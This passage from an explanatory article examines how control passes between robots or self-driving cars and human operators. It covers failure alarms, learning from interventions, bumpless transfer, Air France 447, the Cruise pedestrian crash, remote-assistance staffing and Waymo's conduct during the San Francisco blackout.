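An alarm counts as in time even if it comes at the exact moment of failure, so these results don't guarantee any particular amount of warning. A robot arm may need very little warning because it can stop while someone decides what to do, which a car at speed cannot do. In one demonstration, Podolinsky and colleagues paused the arm before it missed a toy mushroom, moved it towards the target and let it continue.

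### Is the alarm worth acting on?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether acting on alarms improves results. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot at regular intervals and restarted it many times from each point. In some restarts the robot simply continued, and in others it first ran a fixed recovery routine that freezes the arm and pulls it back. These restarts showed when a failing run could still have succeeded.

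Of 66 failures by one vision-language-action model (VLA), only 14 had a saved point from which continuing would probably have worked. Adding a recovery routine raised that number to 34, and the last such point was typically at step 64 of 220. A monitor that looked for a lack of progress raised its alarm later than that, at step 133 on average.

They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if each alarm stops the robot and resets the task. With *p* and *c* as before, the break-even rate is

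*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · *c* · *s* / *l*

where *s* is what stopping a failed run saves and *l* is what interrupting a good run loses. They priced one reset at the cost of ten typical successful runs. In one set of tests *p* was 13.7%, the progress monitor caught 87.9% of failures, and *s* and *l* come to about 0.09 and 1.24 resets. The break-even rate is then about 1%, and the monitor interrupted 7.25% of good runs, so ignoring it would have been cheaper. Even a perfect detector that spotted every failure at once could afford only 2.0 to 3.3%.

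This result depends heavily on the failures being harmless. Every failed run in the study failed only by running out of time, so stopping one saved just a few seconds. If stopping also prevented damage as bad as one reset, *s* would rise to 1.09 and *l* to about 1.40, because the replacement run may do damage too. The break-even rate would then be about 11%, and the same monitor's alarms would be worth acting on, provided that they came before the damage. All the tests were simulations, and the burden of a real reset may be larger or smaller than the one assumed.

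They also warn that detection scores in general can mislead. Failed runs always lasted until the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps separated them perfectly from successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the progress monitor scored 0.979 on whole runs but 0.637 on the early part.

A robot can get help from another AI model instead of a person. *AEGIS* (2026) describes failures in long manipulation tasks as gradually worsening, with signs in the network's activity while there is still time to act. Its robot then passes control to a stronger model that would need too much computation to run all the time.

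### Turning interventions into training data

When someone takes over, the robot gets a record of what it should have done in a situation its own behaviour produced. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such situations, because skilled demonstrators do not make the robot's mistakes. Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, is an established technique that adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the robot. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), from the University of California, Berkeley, limits the work this creates for people by having the robot request help when a situation is new or risky, within a set limit on interventions.

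Later systems extract more from each takeover. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes three of them:

- Sirius gives parts of the record different weights, using an estimate of how far the person trusted the robot.
- RLIF treats the fact that someone intervened as a signal in itself.
- MILE also learns from the moments when the person chose not to intervene.

The system in *Training in Deployment* labels every action as the person's or the robot's and sends improved software back to the robot between attempts in the same session. *ESI* (2026) replaces the human teacher with another AI model.

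*Q-OIL* (2026) analysed people's real corrections and found that they were often not the best available movement and could drift away from what the robot was learning to do. A robot that copied them exactly would copy their flaws. In *BEE* (2026), a model predicts how a person would correct each movement and how consistent the correction would be. The robot follows the predicted correction closely where people are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. For example, if everyone lowers the gripper to the same height but approaches from different sides, the robot keeps close to that height and has more freedom in which side it approaches from.

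If operators take over only when the robot raises an alarm, the training data will be biased, because mistakes the robot doesn't notice are left out unless someone happens to be watching. Successful training also makes failures rarer, so a larger share of alarms will be false. If training cut the failure rate from 20% to 1%, the share of alarms that are true in the earlier example would fall from 82% to 15%. The detector therefore needs to be recalibrated as the robot improves.

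Humanoid robots bring this process into people's homes. When the manufacturer 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it said that owners could schedule a staff member to guide the robot remotely through a chore it had not learned, and that the robot would learn from the session. With scheduled help, the robot doesn't have to detect that it needs an operator, because the owner chooses the time. But the operator can see inside the home, so the robot needs the owner's consent as well as an operator's attention, and it may get neither in the middle of the night. Because homes vary a great deal, a threshold calibrated across many customers could also meet its target on average and still fail badly in one unusual kitchen.

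### The robot that is confidently wrong

Failures are hardest to catch when the robot's software signals no uncertainty. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a robot can miss a grasp and carry on issuing confident movements as if it were holding the object. This happens because a VLA learns to reproduce the movements that people demonstrated, and this training doesn't teach it whether a movement will achieve its purpose.

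*SAFE* tested four ways of measuring such confidence from the probabilities that OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, assigned to its own actions. On new tasks, the best of the four ranked a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 54% of the time, barely better than chance. *SAFE*'s own monitor, which reads the network's internal activity, reached 73% on the same runs, so the network contained some information about failure that its confidence did not reflect. *CalVLA* retrains the robot on the outcomes of its attempts to try to make its confidence fall when it is likely to fail.

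General-purpose language models have a similar problem. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), researchers gave a real robot instructions about objects that might be hidden behind others. When GPT-5.1 made the decisions, the robot tended to commit to the wrong object when it should have moved an obstacle or asked a question. Adding a separate estimate of uncertainty helped. A better camera or gripper would have helped little, because detection and grasping rarely failed.

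Checking the result of a movement is more dependable than relying on the robot's confidence in it. If a gripper has closed completely, it is holding nothing, whatever the software predicted. This check happens after the movement, which is fine for a missed grasp but too late for a cut in the wrong duct. It also needs a sensor that can detect the mistake. In some of the road takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the car had not correctly registered the vehicle ahead, so the driver had to notice the danger without a warning. Where such a mistake would be serious and irreversible, designers cannot rely on the robot's requests for help to determine when a person should be watching.

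## How can control change hands without a jolt?

As control passes to the operator after a request for help, the motor commands should not jump, the operator should keep up with the situation, and the robot and operator should agree on who is in charge. Engineers have a standard way to prevent jumps in the commands, but misunderstandings and disputes over control are much harder to prevent.

### Matching the control signal

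Many machines hold a speed, heading or temperature with a proportional-integral controller. It measures the error, which is the gap between the desired value and the actual one, and calculates

output = *K* · error + *I*

The gain *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error. The integral term *I* is a running total of past errors, scaled by a second gain. It supplies the steady effort the machine needs even when the error is zero, such as the throttle that keeps a car at a constant speed uphill.

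Suppose an operator has set the output to 10 by hand, the gain is 2, and the error is 1.5 when the controller takes over. The gain times the error gives 3. If the integral term is 0, the output drops at once from 10 to 3 and the machine lurches. Bumpless transfer prevents this by working out the integral term from the operator's setting:

*I* = 10 − 2 × 1.5 = 7

The output then starts at 3 + 7 = 10 and changes gradually as the controller responds to new errors.

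Letting the integral term run during manual control can be just as bad. If the integral gain is 0.5 per second, an error of 1.5 that lasts 20 s adds 15 to the integral term, and the output jumps to 18 at the switch. Engineers call this buildup windup. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* explains that it can arise whenever the actuator is not responding to the controller. The code in *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, from a university course, resets the integral term at every step so that the output follows a tracking value, which here would be the operator's setting. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller that does the same, and that adjusts a fixed offset if integral control is off.

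The robot may also stop abruptly when an operator takes over from the machine, because a joystick at rest commands zero speed. To prevent this, designers can have motors move the stick along with the robot, or measure the operator's movements from wherever the stick was when control changed hands.

Bumpless transfer keeps the control output unchanged at handover, even if that output is bad. If the operator was halfway through a hard correction, the controller starts by continuing it.

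### Blending two commands

Instead of switching between two commands, software can mix them:

command = α · human command + (1 − α) · robot command

Here α is the human's share of control, from 0 to 1. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) treat assistance as a blend of this kind. The robot predicts what the user is trying to do, and the software then decides how much weight to give the robot's own way of doing it. They concluded from a user study that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

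It is difficult to choose how much weight to give the operator and the robot. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) gives them equal weight. If the robot's weight instead increases with its confidence, a user can lose control to a robot that is confident in its prediction, as *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) points out. But a robot that helps only when it is very confident may give too little help.

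Blending can also produce a movement that neither side chose. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar and must turn at least 20° to either side to miss it. The operator steers 30° left and the software steers 30° right. Both plans are safe, but with equal weights the robot drives straight into the pillar, and it still hits the pillar for any α between about 0.17 and 0.83. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) warns that a blended action may be worse than either original. According to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), the usual formula assumes that the operator and robot each have a single preferred movement, when there may be several good ones.

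A gradual handover has the same weakness. If α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 1.5 s, the robot points at the pillar for a full second. The numbers change smoothly, but the robot would be safer if it slowed down or stopped before switching plans.

The system in *BlenDAgger* (2026) reduces this problem by giving the person more control when the two commands diverge, when the robot's surroundings look unlike its training data, or when the person makes a large input. The software still smooths the change so that people can adjust to having more or less control, which means the robot may pass briefly through the dangerous middle values of α.

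The robot in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) looks for the action with the lowest expected cost while the user's goal is still uncertain, instead of following the usual predict-then-blend method. Users finished sooner and with less input than under predict-then-blend, but gave mixed ratings because they had to give up some control for speed. People may reasonably prefer a slower robot that does what they tell it.

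Control can also be blended through the control stick. Motors push the stick towards the movement the software recommends, and the operator can give way or resist. The robot follows the stick, so the operator can feel and see the combined command. Stroppa, Selvaggio and colleagues (2021) tried these guiding forces with a soft robot that grows like a vine and places foam cubes. Whether the forces improved performance depended on the operator's expertise, but only two experts and two novices took part, too few to show who benefits in general.

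### What a handover message has to carry

An operator who takes over needs to know the robot's present state, what it was about to do, why it is handing over, and how much time is left. A rescue robot on a slope might report the following.

| Content | Example | Risk if the robot leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| State | Stopped on a slope, left track slipping | The operator looks for the fault in the wrong place |
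| Intention | Was about to reverse one metre | The operator does not expect or allow for the movement |
| Reason | Cannot tell whether the ground will hold | The operator orders the movement that the robot had avoided |
| Time left | Can hold its position for 30 s | The operator rushes, or waits too long |

A driver with seven seconds to take control cannot read a full explanation. The alarm has to convey the urgency and the required action first, and the car can explain further once the driver has steadied it.

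Operators can miss even a short notice that software is taking control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people put test tubes in a rack and did similar tasks by holding one pair of robot arms to move another pair, which they could see only through a camera. Ten worked without assistance. For the other 20, software sometimes took over one arm, either according to geometric rules or when sensors suggested that the operator was frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. A pop-up notice announced the assistance, but people concentrating on the camera image overlooked it, and minor struggles over control followed.

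The handle also moved in the operator's hand while the software was in control, a cue the operator could notice without looking away from the task. This movement should also help when control returns to the person, because the handle has followed the robot arm and already matches its position.

People in the emotion-triggered group rated their overall control at 7.4 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for those who worked unaided. But they completed only 40% of the test-tube task on average, while the unaided group completed 53%. The software identified the operator's state correctly just 26% of the time, so reading emotions probably doesn't explain the better ratings.

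A related danger is mode confusion, in which an operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. The same push on a joystick may drive a robot into an obstacle in one mode and have no effect in another. A small on-screen label shows the current mode, but operators tend to notice it only if they already suspect it has changed.

### How pilots exchange control

Flight instructors teach a spoken routine for handing over control of an aircraft. The pilot giving up control says "you have control", the other pilot replies "I have control", and the first pilot confirms with "you have control". The first pilot keeps flying until the reply comes. This prevents a gap in which nobody is flying and keeps both pilots from flying at once.

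The handover routine settles only who is in control. A pilot can take over correctly and still not know what the aircraft is doing, so crews add a briefing when there is time. A fault can disconnect the autopilot before anyone has accepted control.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) describes two very different handovers within ten minutes.

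The first handover was calm. Before taking his rest, the captain listened as the two copilots briefed each other on the turbulence ahead, the cloud layer and a failed connection with air traffic control. The copilot in the right seat, who was the captain's relief, was the pilot flying, and the other copilot monitored him.

Ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and control passed to a pilot who had no warning and no reliable speed reading.

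| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot and then autothrust disconnect. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. |
| 11 s | The other pilot notes that they have lost the speeds and that the flight control mode has changed. |
| 31 s | The speed on the left display becomes valid again. |
| 42 s | Guidance bars reappear on the displays, set for a climb of 1,400 ft per minute. |
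| 46 s | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 s. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| 1 min 32 s | The other pilot says "controls to the left" and takes priority. The pilot flying takes it back almost at once without saying so. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns to the cockpit. |
| About 3 min 40 s | Both pilots move their sticks at the same time. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. |

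The pilot flying took over immediately, but this didn't help because his first movements were far too large. He moved the stick almost from one side to the other and raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the BEA's explanation that the disconnection startled him and caused an emotional shock.

Control of the engines, by contrast, passed smoothly. When the autothrust disconnected, a function called thrust lock held the thrust at its latest value. But the crew had just chosen a lower speed, so the engines were held at 84%, a setting suited only to a brief slowdown, when level flight required 95%. The thrust rose again 18 s after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already climbing fast.

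The crew received many messages but little explanation. The monitoring pilot read out the loss of autothrust and the change of flight control mode, but the screen displayed no procedure to follow. An alert tone, which neither pilot cancelled, sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The BEA thinks the pilots may have thought they faced a much more complicated problem than the loss of airspeed, and they never connected that loss with the procedure for it.

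The pilots also faced two kinds of mode confusion. In its normal mode, the A330's software keeps the aircraft from stalling, but this protection had been lost. The monitoring pilot mentioned the change aloud, but the BEA considers it possible that the pilot flying did not understand what it meant and still believed the aircraft could not stall. The guidance bars, which had helped to hold the cruising altitude before the disconnection, now indicated a climb. Neither pilot called out the new mode, and the BEA thinks the pilot flying probably followed the bars without noticing the change. The recordings cannot prove what he believed, but his inputs are consistent with this account.

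The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying later correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. He could easily have concluded that pushing down was causing the problem. The BEA also found that crews in earlier incidents had often doubted the stall warning.

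The two pilots also lost track of who had control. An A330's sidesticks are not mechanically linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. A pilot can press a button to take priority, but if neither does, the flight computers blend the two inputs without any arbitration by adding them together, so opposite movements cancel out. The BEA could not explain why the pilot flying took priority back, and saw it as evidence that the division of work had broken down.

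The captain then took part in a third failed handover. His colleagues told him they had lost control and "tried everything", but they could not describe what had happened because they didn't understand it. He would have had to question them about the sequence of events while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 ft per minute.

A better handover might not have saved the flight, since the BEA also criticises the control inputs and points to gaps in the pilots' understanding of high-altitude flight. But during the first half minute, the monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent several times. The BEA considers his instructions imprecise, because he gave no target altitude or nose angle, but probably sufficient for the short term. If the display had explained the fault and given a safe nose angle and thrust, he could at least have asked for specific values.

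### When either side can take control

Pilots wait for a reply before letting go of the controls, but in mixed-initiative control either the operator or the robot's software may take over at any time. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) presents such a system for a robot that could drive itself or follow a joystick. The software compares the robot's motion with the motion a route planner would expect on the way to the goal. If the difference is large, the software passes control to the other side.

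Two experiments modelled on disaster response, one in simulation and one with a real robot, tested the system. An operator who could switch between the two modes navigated better than one who could only use the joystick. In simulation, letting the software also switch modes improved navigation further, reduced the operator's workload and improved performance on a second task, mentally rotating objects.

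With the real robot, a serious problem arose called conflict for control, in which the operator and the software repeatedly override each other. For example, an operator may leave the planned route to look at something. The software has no measure of curiosity, so it detects only poor progress and takes over, and the operator then takes control back.

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, tried to break the cycle by giving the software information about the operator. A webcam tracked whether the operator was facing the screen, and an algorithm estimated which place the operator was heading for. Their rules, in order of priority, were roughly:

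1. If the operator is looking away, do not hand over control, and take over if the robot is moving under manual control.
2. If the operator is exploring a place of interest, do not interfere.
3. Otherwise, switch when progress is poor, unless the robot is reversing.

Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site twice, once with the old system and once with the new one. They had to inspect five points along the way and were interrupted by mental rotation problems.

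| Average per run | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| All switches | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Completion time | 283 s | 272 s |

Ten people had no collisions with the new system, compared with five before. Completion time and overall workload did not differ significantly. The paper gives *p* = 0.23 for the collision result, which would not be significant either, but this looks like a misprint because the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.023.

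The old system changed control about once every ten seconds, which hardly gave operators time to understand the scene before they lost control again. With the new system, operators also made fewer switches themselves, about 11 instead of 17, probably because they had less need to take control back. Collisions often happened during conflicts in tight spaces, and operators who had collisions mostly blamed the conflicts.

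These are good results for such a simple addition, but the participants were not expert operators, and the software relied on prior information about the area. In a collapsed building, nobody can list in advance the places worth exploring. Also, a webcam, like driver monitoring, can confirm that someone is facing the right way but not that they understand what they see.

### Giving control back to the robot

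Designers tend to pay less attention to the return of control, although it can surprise people just as badly. An operator who lets go of a joystick may want the robot to continue, or may want to stop and think.

*A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed construction robot that blends the operator's commands with its own, using fixed weights for each stage of a job, such as approaching a wall or drilling. While the operator squeezes a grip button, the human command replaces the blend completely, within limits on speed and force. When the operator lets go, the blend resumes. This is quick, but the robot also regains control if the operator's tired hand slips.

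The robot arm in da Silva, Godoy and colleagues (2026), *From Perception to Assistance*, changes modes only on a deliberate signal from the operator, who raises one finger for assisted manual control or two for autonomous operation. In the assisted mode, the software pulls the arm towards a chosen object only when the arm is within 0.4 m of it, and the operator's command always outweighs this correction. The robot tracks the same object in both modes, so it does not have to search for the target again when it takes over.

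Assisted control succeeded in every trial of turning a valve and moving an object, while autonomous operation succeeded in four out of five trials of each. Chen and colleagues, working with ten novice operators, similarly found that although full autonomy worked best when conditions matched the robot's calibration, shared control coped better with disturbances too large for the autonomous routine to correct. An operator who takes over because of such a disturbance should therefore check that it has passed before handing back control.

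The robot also needs up-to-date information. A door may have closed or the goal may have changed while the person was driving, so the robot should discard its old plan and make a new one from its present position. If there is time, it can show the operator its next movement and wait for confirmation. Panagopoulos and colleagues cite a similar approach in a manufacturing system by Owan and colleagues, where control changes hands only when one side proposes it and the other agrees.

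Confirmation takes time, however. If each confirmation took 2 s, confirming the 28 switches in an average run with the old mixed-initiative system would add almost a minute to a task that lasts less than five minutes. Spoken or on-screen confirmation therefore suits rare and serious transfers, such as letting a surgical robot make its next cut. For frequent, small transfers, a handle that moves in the operator's hand is quicker and harder to overlook.

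## What happens when no one answers in time?

If the operator can't take control because they are asleep, busy with another robot or cut off by a broken link, the robot has to use a fallback that its designers chose in advance. It may slow down, stop, hold its position, return home or, on a road, pull over.

Under the SAE standard for driving automation, a vehicle that cannot finish its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and that the standard explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

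In letters to Senator Markey, Aurora and six other companies describe several fallbacks. Aurora's trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. A Motional car that remote staff cannot help stays where it stopped, and the company may send a field worker. A Waymo car that loses contact drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that such plans assume the car can get off the road without advice. The objection is fair for a car that requested help because it could not find a way past an obstacle, but weaker for one that lost contact while driving normally.

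| Fallback | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A quiet street | A motorway, where following traffic may hit the robot |
| Stop at once | A warehouse floor | A railway crossing, a junction or the exit of a fire station |
| Pull over | A road with a clear shoulder | Anywhere, if a person is under the vehicle |
| Hold position | A drone with a full battery | A surgical arm that is pulling on tissue |
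| Return home | Open country in light wind | A route with obstacles, or a launch point that has moved |
| Cut the power | A bolted-down arm with brakes | A walking robot or a drone, which falls |

The right fallback depends on the robot's surroundings, but the robot often needs a fallback because it has misread them. Choosing one is easier when the link to the operator has broken, since the robot may still perceive its surroundings correctly.

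### Robots that fall

An industrial arm usually has brakes that lock when the power goes off, so an emergency stop can simply cut the power. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without those corrections, a robot modeled as a weight on a rigid pole 0.9 m high, already leaning by 1°, would reach a 45° lean in about 1.4 s. A real robot's knees would also go slack, and it could hit the floor in as little as half a second.

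Designers can have the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off. This takes time and working motors, and it may be impossible on a staircase. It also delays the stop for someone whose hand is caught in a joint. Anyone who presses the emergency button because the robot has come too close may be standing where it will fall. It may be better to freeze the arms first while the legs keep balancing, and to make a full power cut a separate command. Four-legged robots have less far to fall and can usually lie down.

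A drone that loses its radio link can hover, land, continue its planned route or fly home. Many small drones climb to a preset height and then fly straight back to the recorded launch point. The climb helps them clear trees and houses, but a drone flying under a bridge would hit the underside. If the pilot launched from a boat that has since moved, the drone may return to open water.

Wind can also make the trip home much longer than the trip out. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s travels 3 km downwind in a 10 m/s wind. It gets there in 2 minutes, but on the way back it moves at only 5 m/s over the ground and needs 10 minutes. If the trip out used half its charge, the drone would come down far short of home. Landing on the spot saves the battery but may put the drone on a road or in a crowd. The pilot knows the site, so it makes sense for the pilot to choose the fallback before each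 flight.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal when a human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car had no passengers, and nobody was supervising it remotely in real time. It hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

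Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the crash and the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman combined their reports into one timeline.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is accelerating towards it at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
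| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the Cruise car's camera. |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. The car is travelling at 18.4 mph. |
| −0.25 s | The car's software commands steering and braking. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software wrongly identifies a side impact. |
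| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops. |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to live video and sound. The car is already moving. |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode, which brings the car gradually to a stop. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

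Only the software could have reacted fast enough to prevent the first impact. When the woman entered the lane, the car had about 6.6 m in which to stop. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed 4.8 m, which left about 0.2 s to react. No remote operator and hardly any driver could respond in that time. Exponent calculated that immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the car waited about half a second.

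According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman quotes a more critical passage, which lists the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane as a contributing factor. The car's camera recorded the Nissan hitting the pedestrian 2.9 s before the car did, so the car could have been careful without foreseeing the Nissan's behaviour, but its software did not treat that first collision as a reason to slow down.

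The pullover is harder to excuse, since the car no longer needed to act quickly. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving again to reach its minimal risk condition. The woman had been partly hidden from the car's laser sensors (lidar), so the software miscalculated her position. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. If her body had not made a wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

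Exponent found no hardware or software failure, although an error in the car's map contributed to the decision to move. The car followed its design, which depended on the car interpreting the collision correctly. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have investigated before driving on.

If the car had stayed where it was for even ten seconds, the remote staff could probably have kept it there. The staff, contractors in Arizona, later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. The waiting rule favoured staying put, because an answer was likely to come soon, ten more seconds in the lane of a 25 mph street would have added little risk, and moving could do irreversible harm. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from the remote staff before it moved again.

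His rule would leave more cars in traffic lanes, and San Francisco had already complained that Cruise's cars caused congestion and got in the way of emergency crews. But a collision that may involve a pedestrian is rare enough to justify the obstruction. If nobody answers, the car should stay put and call for in-person help.

A similar design is still in use. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its staff should receive a collision alert within about a tenth of a second, but that its cars pull over after a collision with or without their confirmation. Whether this is safe depends on how reliably the car can rule out a person underneath it, which Waymo does not explain in the letter.

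A second handover failed inside the company. The contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then did not volunteer this to regulators, and on 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives and it later laid off 24% of its staff. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Koopman agrees but thinks this leaves out the engineering, since better leadership alone would not have stopped the car from moving.

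### Few people, many robots

Cruise's staff connected within five seconds. Operators take longer to answer when each one covers many robots, and companies arrange it this way because hiring one operator per robot would remove much of the saving from automation.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) covers the largest such operation described in the letters, with about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The car starts each request, and software assigns it to a free agent who has passed the training for that type of task. The agent may check whether a car is clean or suggest a path round an obstacle, and is then free to take another request. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

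Waymo's cars also ask for help when they could confidently proceed, because extra context may still be useful. They resolve the vast majority of such situations without assistance (Waymo, 2024), so many requests are precautionary. A prompt answer is less important for these requests, but they add to the total number.

Tesla's staff can do more. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, when everything else has failed, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. They can therefore clear a junction without waiting for a field worker or the police. But driving a car remotely occupies one person for the whole manoeuvre and requires a good connection, so it would work poorly if hundreds of cars stopped at once.

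In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman rejects the industry's argument that assistants have no role in safety because they are not driving. The onboard software must prevent collisions by itself, as the companies say, but a stationary car can still endanger people, for instance by blocking an ambulance. Safety then depends on how soon someone tells the car to move.

The number of robots that one person can support is called the fan-out. A common estimate is

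fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to help it. While one robot works alone, the person can help a number of others equal to the neglect time divided by the interaction time. If each robot needs help after every 20 minutes (1,200 s) and each answer takes 30 s, one person can support 1,200 / 30 + 1 = 41 robots. Waymo's published figures come to about 43 vehicles per agent, but the 20 minutes and 30 s used here are assumptions, and not all of Waymo's vehicles are on the road at once.

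The estimate also assumes that requests arrive one after another, without overlapping. With 41 robots, the person is busy every second, and any overlap causes a delay. In a standard queueing model with the same averages but random timing, a robot waits about 2 minutes 20 seconds before the person starts on its request. With 20 robots, the wait falls to 23 seconds.

Sharing operators shortens the wait a great deal. If 70 people serve 2,870 robots from a common queue, there are still 41 robots per person, but the wait is only about 16 s because somebody usually becomes free soon. This is a good reason for Waymo to pool its agents, but pooling works only as long as the robots get into difficulty independently of one another.

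A single event can make all the cars request help at once. If 1,000 cars do so and each answer takes 30 s, the 70 agents need about 7 minutes to clear the queue, and the average car gets its answer after nearly 4 minutes. A manager who looked only at daily averages would miss this delay and conclude that the fleet had enough staff.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's engineers had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car also sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it could go.

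Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission gives the most detailed account. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose well above normal and replies slowed. Cars waiting for confirmation stayed at the junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

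Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least 120 s and met the regulator's definition of a "stoppage event", in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo says the total also includes ordinary traffic delays, and that some stops have to be reviewed to tell whether the car needed help.

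SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which cannot be right if only 829 were in the area. It probably counted each stop as a separate car. Cars averaged just under two long stops each.

SFCTA describes more serious consequences than Waymo does. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move and declines to speculate about the effect on their work. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

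The city could not get through to the company either. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie then phoned Waymo's chief executive. Lurie says in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the company took its cars off the road when he asked but should have been more proactive.

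At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo accepted responsibility for the communication failures. It said it had not paused the service immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. The electricity company's forecasts of when the power would return had also been too optimistic.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which suggests that their driving was mostly adequate and that the checks caused much of the trouble. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and the checks had worked in smaller outages. According to its filing, the cars wait until an agent deals with the request. The first version of the Electric Elves, office assistants that asked their users a question and waited indefinitely, worked in a similar way. Waiting is reasonable when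 an answer takes seconds, but the cars needed another plan for answers that took minutes.

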